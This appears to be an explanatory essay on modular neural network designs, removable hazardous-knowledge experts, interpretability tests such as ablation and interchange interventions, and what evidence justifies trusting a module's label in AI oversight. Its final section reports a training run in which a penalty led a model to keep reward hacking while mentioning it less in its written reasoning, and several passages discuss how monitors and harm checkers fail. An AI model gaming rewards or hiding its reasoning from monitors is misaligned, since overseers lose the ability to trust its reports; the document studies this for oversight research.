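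Absorption seems to require that the part stays active on unlabelled text. The researchers compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject an expert used only for text labelled with that subject. One subject was children's stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories lacked labels, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The general expert had been trained on the unlabelled ones along with everything else, and had become better at forest stories than the forest expert.

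The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so deletion alone didn't show that they had a special role in virology. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily the ability returned. The loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. This showed that the neurons had a special role in virology, although the model had also come to depend on them for ordinary text.

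Routing can also assign behaviours to parts. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two experts, one for walking to a diamond on a small grid and one for walking to a ghost. When the trainers could see which the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from that attempt. They then steered the agent with the diamond expert. When they could check only 5 percent of the squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking.

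### Giving a subject its own weights from the start

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed the damage to ordinary text by changing the forward pass as well. To make biology removable, they divided the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
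| Labelled as not biology | All except the biology weights | The rest |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second group teaches the rest of the network to manage without the biology weights, so deleting them later does less harm.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at biology than models of equal general ability trained without the biology articles. Articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology, and absorption probably moved part of it into the reserved weights. This training took about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

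The researchers then retrained the model on biology. It needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model, as did a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal response to unwanted text, needed only 50. So deleting the weights removed knowledge that RMU had mostly hidden, but anyone with enough biology text could still restore it.

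To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. The fraction of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into other weights also fell as models got larger, though the largest had only 64 million weights. Spanish and English are an easy case because most of their words differ, whereas biology and medicine share much of their vocabulary.

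Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of four subjects its own small module in every layer: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator, rather than a router, decides which modules are on. After removing a module, the researchers measure the model's remaining ability as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through its training.

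These ratios don't fall to zero. In a trial with children's stories, removing the module for stories about deadlines left a ratio of 0.61. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, because most of what is needed to predict them can be learned from other stories. The "deadline module" therefore contains at most what deadline stories add to the other stories, not everything the model can do with deadline stories.

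When half of the training text for the four specialist subjects and the general core had no labels, the ratio after removal was 0.60. Filtering out only the labelled specialist text gave a ratio of 0.85. The method's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But labelled specialist text still changed the shared core half of the time, because blocking these changes completely makes the modules less capable. The core therefore learned some virology directly. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning, which turns a model into an assistant, would preserve the separation.

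Ablations in this family of methods mainly support claims of necessity and exclusivity. Switching a module back on restores the ability, which also supports a claim of performance, but only for the module and core together. The evidence for generality is weaker because most tests measured how well a model predicts more text of the same kind.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts in three existing mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the router favoured most for hazardous text compared with ordinary text, and weakened the originals. They then trained only the copies on hazardous text, and only the originals on ordinary text, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms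 trained the router to separate the two kinds of text. This method requires a collection of each kind of text, but developers don't have to label all the original training data.

In the main result, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered 80.8 percent of questions on hazardous biology with the new experts and 32.4 percent without them (guessing would get 25 percent). Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 80.1 to 77.2 percent.

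But these figures come after a clean-up step, in which the researchers applied RMU to the experts that would remain. Their results for another model, Intern-S2, make it possible to separate the two steps:

| Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | New experts present | New experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After the clean-up | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Before the clean-up, removing the new experts lowered the score by 15 points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely lowered it, so the new experts had a special role. But most of the ability survived without them because the model had another source for it. The new experts made a difference of 32 points only after RMU had disrupted that other source.

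Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the knowledge, because putting them back restores it. But RMU scrambles the way the original experts process biology text, and the new experts receive 65 to 76 percent of the routing for such text. Part of the recovery may come from text bypassing the scrambled experts and using knowledge that the shared layers still hold.

Further training weakened the separation. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, with the life-science material removed, accuracy without the new experts rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6 to 55.0 percent in Intern-S2. Accuracy rose much higher in models treated with RMU alone, to 78.3 and 82.0 percent. However, Jin and colleagues removed the new experts only after this training, so those experts could have absorbed some of what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the model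 without the new experts would be training it without them.

"Hazardous knowledge" is also too narrow a label for what these models lost. Biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the models' scores.

### Experts for language, logic, people and the world

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned broader roles. They copied every layer of a small language model four times and named the copies after functions that networks in the human brain perform: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer.

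Training had three stages. The first used 3,055 worked answers, most of them written by OpenAI's o1 model. GPT-4o assigned each sentence to one of the four experts, and the sentence trained that expert. The second stage trained only the router. The third trained everything on 939,000 ordinary examples, with nothing to keep the experts in their roles.

In the version with 1 billion weights, the routing hardly changed during the third stage, but the experts' functions could still have changed because all their weights were free to change. The ablations are better evidence that the experts kept their functions. Removing the logic expert from the finished models greatly reduced their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Removing the language expert harmed nearly everything, as expected, since most tokens pass through it in the early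 layers whatever the subject. On two broader exams, some groups of questions depended on several experts.

These results support the claim that the logic expert is necessary, but they aren't a double dissociation. None of the four ablation benchmarks mainly tests reasoning about other people, so there is no matching result for the social expert, only sample conversations that became more or less empathetic. The logic expert also handles more of the tokens in a mathematics problem than the social expert does, so removing it takes away more of the computation.

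A test borrowed from neuroscience gave mixed evidence that the experts matched their labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for the units that responded most selectively to language, difficult reasoning and reasoning about other people's thoughts. The units for difficult reasoning were mostly in the logic expert. The language units were mostly in the language expert in early layers but in the world expert in later ones. The test for social reasoning didn't clearly pick out the social expert, though it used only ten pairs of examples.

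Dividing the model into experts reduced accuracy slightly, and more on some tests than on others. The four-expert version, built from a model with 3 billion weights, scored 57.2 percent on one set of mathematics problems and 45.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.0 and 48.6 percent for an undivided model trained on the same data. The four-expert version also stores four copies of every layer.

The most informative result came when AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the training with a more standard design, in which the experts share their attention mechanism. The version with 1 billion weights specialised as intended, but those with 1.7 billion and 3 billion did not, even though the names, examples and training stages were the same for all three.

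### Experts designed to be readable

Another approach lets the experts learn their own roles and tries to make what they learn easier to interpret. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that such neurons are less common when a layer has many neurons and few are active at once. Its design, MoE-X, sets negative activity to zero, and the router favors the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

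They tested MoE-X on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. One score measures how well the best single neuron identifies each property of the board. MoE-X scored 0.428, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model 0.424 and an undivided model 0.356, so nearly all of MoE-X's gain over the undivided model came from having experts. This agrees with a finding by Herbst and colleagues that ordinary experts mix fewer unrelated concepts than undivided layers. MoE-X had a clearer lead on a second score, which measures how well the whole board can be reconstructed from a model's neurons. It scored 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary mixture-of-experts model and 0.61 for the undivided model.

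Two earlier designs meant to be interpretable, SoLU and Monet, scored 0.28 to 0.31 on the first measure, below the undivided model, so the label "interpretable" was wrong for both in this test.

At predicting web text, MoE-X performed about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, with the small version slightly worse and the medium version slightly better. However, it supports none of the four claims in advance, because nobody assigns its parts a function. It may make a neuron's label easier to find, but someone still has to test whether the neuron has the effect the label implies.

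*EMO* (2026) routes all the tokens in a document to experts from one shared pool, so that groups of experts can form around subjects without anyone labelling the text. This avoids the cost and bias of subject labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each group does. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses simple statistical models as experts, including decision trees. Anyone can follow a small decision tree's rules for any input, so, as with the Celsius function, we know what it computes even on inputs nobody has tested. However, each expert can apply only a simple rule.

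### What a training history is worth

The best argument for these methods is that they give researchers a reason to expect a function before testing for it. Researchers who search a finished network for a virology part may find one by chance, as Juola and Plunkett's lesions showed. If they choose the part before training and send the virology text there, they can't have picked it for its striking test result.

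Davies's use of Bayes' theorem shows how much training history can matter. Suppose an ablation result is five times as likely if a label is right as if it is wrong. If the odds that the label was right were 1 to 4 before the test, the result raises them to 5 to 4. If a suitable training history had already raised the odds to 4 to 1, the same result raises them to 20 to 1.

But a model's training history can't replace the test. Anyone who relied on the training recipe alone would have trusted the labels in AlKhamissi and colleagues' failed versions as much as those in the successful one. The history also goes out of date when someone trains the model further, as Jin and colleagues' results show.

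A more basic reason for caution is that masks control which weights learn from an example, not which weights the finished network uses. A virology module could learn to act as a switch that brings out knowledge held in the shared layers. Deleting the module would then lower the virology score just as deleting the knowledge would. Retraining can help tell these cases apart, because knowledge still in the shared layers should come back quickly, as it did after RMU.

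## What evidence would justify relying on a module's label in oversight?

Several proposals for safer AI would let people oversee a system by inspecting or restricting one part at a time. These proposals work only if each part does what its label describes.

### Proposals that separate the parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, rather than as a single mind that pursues goals. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design. Neither would need its own money or a goal that continues after the job is done.

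Companies now build many services from the same large language model with different instructions. The designer and the checker may then be the same model, so a gap in what it learned about bridges would affect both.

In the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun divided an agent into modules. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers would fix part of the cost module by hand, and training could not change it, so we would know what that part computes, as we do with the function that converts temperatures to Celsius. But its inputs come from the learned world model, so a fixed penalty for injuring people works only if the numbers meant to represent injuries actually represent them.

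In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

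The best argument for designs like these is that they let people inspect the system and intervene at specific points. If a planner passes its plan to the rest of the system as text, someone can read the plan before anything happens, keep a record of it, and compare it with what the system then did. A module with a narrow job also receives fewer kinds of input than a whole system, so tests can cover a larger share of them. When something goes wrong, people may be able to tell from the records which part failed.

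Restricted access is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on what a module has learned. Engineers can check that a planner cannot make payments by inspecting its connections and permissions, as they would in any other software. They need a different kind of evidence to establish that a cost module measures harm, because that depends on what the module has learned to compute.

### Swapping one sum for another

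An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which researchers first work out what answer a part's label implies. They then replace the part's state on one input with its state from another and compare the network's new answer with the predicted one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. One module in such a network might be labeled "adds the first two numbers".

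1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and save the module's state. If the label is right, this state represents 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but paste in the saved state. The rest of the network should now add 9 to 3 and answer 12.

Other answers would suggest that the module does something else:

| What the module contributes | Answer after the swap |
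|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

The network answers 6 on the original input in all four cases, so nobody could distinguish them by checking its ordinary answers. A probe might not distinguish them either, because it could find the sum of the first two numbers in a module that the rest of the network ignores.

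One swap isn't enough, because some pairs of inputs give the same result whether or not the label is right. If the saved state comes from 2, 1 and 3, the answer should stay at 6 if the label is right, but it would also stay at 6 if the module held the total or did nothing.

Geiger and colleagues connect these swaps to a theory called causal abstraction. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and match each quantity in it to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of these quantities has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. With numbers from 0 to 9, the network has 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs to swap between. The algorithm passes if the network gives the predicted answer for every pair and a similar test succeeds for the part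 that holds the third number.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes ablation, activation patching and several other methods in terms of causal abstraction. Replacing a part's value with one from another input avoids the unusual values that setting it to zero can produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that it may be more natural to give parts of a neural network only values that arise in it.

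### The accuracy score

Researchers summarise the results as interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer / all swaps tried

A module's score needs to be reported with the score that an ignored module would get, because even a module that the network ignores scores above zero. If all the numbers from 0 to 9 are equally likely, two random pairs have the same sum 6.7 percent of the time. In those cases the predicted answer is the same as the original one, so an ignored module passes the test. When the answer is only yes or no, an ignored module can easily score 50 percent or more.

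A network can answer every question correctly and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs. The network is right on all four combinations of inputs but fails six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs, times two intermediate quantities in the algorithm), so its IIA is 81.25 percent. Training it on the swaps raised the score to 100 percent without changing its ordinary answers. This is another way to make parts match their labels, but the designers have to know the algorithm in advance.

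*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes perfect scores as unlikely for complex tasks and treats a lower score as a measure of approximate agreement. That is reasonable for research, but someone overseeing a system also needs to know which swaps failed, because a score of 95 percent is much less reassuring if the failures all involve dangerous requests.

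Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, a language model they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In each layer, they searched for 256 directions in the model's activity that behaved like a chosen quantity. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, but no partial sum fitted well, so "the layer that adds the first two numbers" would have been a poor label for any of those layers.

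The total of all three numbers scored perfectly in every layer, even the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. This is because 256 directions can carry everything about the input that affects the answer, so swapping them replaces the entire problem. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for a vague label. The label "problem solver" would pass this test almost anywhere in a network, as long as the part carried enough information.

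Pîslar and colleagues got more accurate descriptions by using different algorithms for different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained. The more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurate the description became. A module label could likewise be more accurate if it applied only to stated kinds of input.

### When the map does the computing

A designer's module is a known set of neurons, but in an undivided network, researchers first have to find the part that corresponds to each quantity in the algorithm. They often do this by training a rotation of the network's activity until swaps along certain directions have the predicted effects. The rotation that separated the mixed signals a and b in the two-neuron example is of this kind.

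The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that the activity in every layer still identifies the exact input, and that every possible answer can result from some pattern of activity in each layer.

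Under these assumptions, a flexible map can perform the computation that is then attributed to the network. It can identify both inputs from the network's activity, calculate the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce a pattern of activity that leads to that output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm first records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse, and then picks a name. With flexible maps, it scored 100 percent on untrained language models with random weights.

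In a further experiment, the map scored low when the test used different names from those it was trained on. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general step in the model's computation. Overseers should therefore ask for scores on new material, and for the score the same procedure gets on an untrained copy of the network.

Allowing only linear maps also helps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model holding such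 a quantity in a non-linear form, though small recurrent networks do. This gives some support to using linear maps for language models, but the support is weaker because researchers have mostly looked for linear forms.

Modular designs have an advantage when the part in question is a whole module with a fixed boundary, because researchers can swap its entire state without training a map that might itself do the computing. They also can't leave out inconvenient directions. If the state carries information the label doesn't describe, that information is swapped too and may change the answer in ways the label doesn't predict.

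### Several explanations for one network

Knowing where a part is doesn't establish what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check a very large number of possible explanations.

Eighty-five different subnetworks gave all the right answers on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. A search in the other direction started from just two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might be. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

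These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they propose the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR can also be explained in unusually many ways because it has only four combinations of inputs, so two proposals about what a neuron does have few chances to make different predictions. In networks trained to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose, up to four.

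Larger networks had more explanations. Searches that started from subnetworks typically found 38 interpretations when the hidden layers had two neurons each, and 910,000 when they had five. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked. Nobody can count the explanations for a large language model in this way, but these results give no reason to expect just one.

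Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters if several explanations fit the same network. On a practical view, an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and help people control it, so several could be equally good. Before applying that view to oversight, I would ask which inputs the predictions cover.

 For an overseer, it matters when two explanations agree on every input tested so far but not on those the system will meet later.

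Suppose a harm checker could be detecting either harmful plans or violent words. Both explanations might fit thousands of ordinary plans, but they predict different results for a plan to "kill the frozen process", which is harmless, and for one to "forward the payroll file to this address", which may not be. A few dozen plans like these would be more useful for choosing between the explanations than thousands for which both predict the same result.

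### Matching tests to claims

To say that a module does what its label describes is to make up to four claims, about performance, necessity, exclusivity and generality. Each needs its own tests:

| Claim | Tests | Supporting result | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: the part carries out the named task | Check its outputs against correct ones; swap its state between inputs | The outputs are right, and swaps change the final answer as predicted | A vague label, or a map flexible enough to fit anything |
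| Necessity: the system needs the part for the task | Ablate it alone, together with possible back-ups, and against random ablations of equal size | The ability falls much further than after random ablations | Replacement values that disrupt other parts |
| Exclusivity: the part does nothing else of importance | Measure other abilities after ablation; use probes and leakage tests; swap states between inputs that differ only in ways the label ignores | Other abilities survive, the output carries no extra information, and the swaps change nothing | Functions and information that nobody thought to test for |
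| Generality: all this holds on new inputs | Repeat the tests on new kinds of input | The results stay the same | New inputs that closely resemble the old ones |

Repeating the tests after retraining also shows whether the label applies to systems trained with the same recipe or only to one trained version.

### A planner and a harm checker

An invented office assistant shows what an overseer could conclude from such results. It has three learned modules. The planner turns a request into a list of steps in English. The harm checker receives the steps and scores them from 0 to 1. The executor receives the request, the steps and the score, and is supposed to carry out the steps unless the score is above 0.5. All the tests take place on a copy of the system that can't affect anything real.

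**Output checks.** Suppose people label 500 plans as harmful and 500 as harmless. The checker flags 480 of the harmful plans and 25 of the harmless ones, so it agrees with the labels 95.5 percent of the time. The overseer can report this agreement rate for similar plans, but can't say that the checker prevents harm, because the executor might carry out flagged plans anyway.

Most of the plans the checker flags could still be harmless. If only one plan in 1,000 is harmful in everyday use, then 100,000 plans include 100 harmful ones, and the checker flags about 96 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the harmless plans, or 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged plans would be harmful.

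The engineers take 200 pairs of requests and paste the plan for one into the run for the other. The executor follows the pasted plan in 140 cases. In the other 60, all of which involve one-step requests, it does what the original request asked. The overseer can say that the plan determines what the system does when a request needs several steps, but can't rely on the plan to predict what the system will do when a request needs only one.

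The engineers could stop the executor from receiving the request, but they would still need to check, as with the translator's draft, that the executor treats the words of the plan as a human reader would.

They also swap the checker's scores between plans. When they give 100 harmless plans a score from a harmful one, the executor stops in 99 cases, so the overseer can say that a high score nearly always stops it. If the engineers replace this learned response with a line of code that blocks every plan scoring above 0.5, they no longer need to test whether high scores stop the executor, because the code guarantees it. This doesn't show that the score measures harm.

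**Ablation.** The engineers next send the system harmful requests and replace the checker's scores with scores from harmless plans to remove its influence. The planner also refuses some requests, so they repeat the test with plans from an earlier version of the planner that never refused.

| What the engineers remove | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| The checker's scores | 3% |
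| The planner's refusals | 4% |
| Both | 60% |

The last row shows that the planner compensates for the checker, which is why the checker looks almost useless in the first two rows. The overseer can say that either safeguard stops most of these requests without the other and that the system needs at least one of them, but should not credit the checker alone with the low rate of harm. Other parts may also compensate for a missing module, as in the self-repairing language models, so engineers should look for back-ups that nobody designed.

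For harmless plans, a probe predicts from the checker's decimal score whether the request was in French or English with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the engineers swap scores between 500 pairs of harmless French and English plans, the executor's actions don't change. The overseer can say that the score leaks the request's language but that the executor showed no sign of using it. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 would remove most of this leak.

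After some improvements, the checker catches all 300 new harmful plans in a test. If it missed a fraction p of such plans, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. The overseer can therefore be reasonably confident that the checker misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful plans drawn in the same way.

That figure doesn't apply to other kinds of plans. The engineers then test the checker on 40 harmful plans that involve accounting software the assistant has never used, and it misses 12 of them. The label "harm checker" needs an exception for that software, and the company might reasonably keep the assistant from using it until the checker improves.

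The engineers train the whole system five times from different random weights, using the original learned executor. The score controls the executor in three versions but not in the other two. The overseer can rely on the label in those three versions, but can't assume it will be accurate in another version trained the same way. Even five successes out of five would not be strong evidence about a sixth version, since a training procedure that failed 45 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

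How many of these tests a label needs depends on what people use it for. An engineer looking for a bug can start from a label that is right most of the time. A company that wants to drop human review because the system has a harm checker needs evidence for all four claims, from the version of the system it plans to use.

### Written reasoning under a penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. "Reasoning" is also a label, though for a channel rather than a module, and people who monitor these models rely on the text to learn how a model reached its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a case in which training made such a channel less informative.

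The case concerns reward hacking, which is earning a high grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

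Someone who monitored the run by counting those words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably increased. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to about 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words.

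This was a single small run, and the 26 percent refers to signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases. But Google also did a comparable run after it hid the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. That makes the penalty a much better explanation than training in general.

This is the opposite of leakage, because the channel ended up carrying less than its label describes. A test at the start of the run would have found about 89 percent of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, but that figure would have been badly out of date by the end.

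The office assistant could develop the same problem if its engineers trained the planner to get low scores from the harm checker. The planner might learn to produce safer plans or to describe the same actions in milder words, and the scores would fall either way. To find out which had happened, the engineers would have to compare the plans with a separate record of what the executor did.
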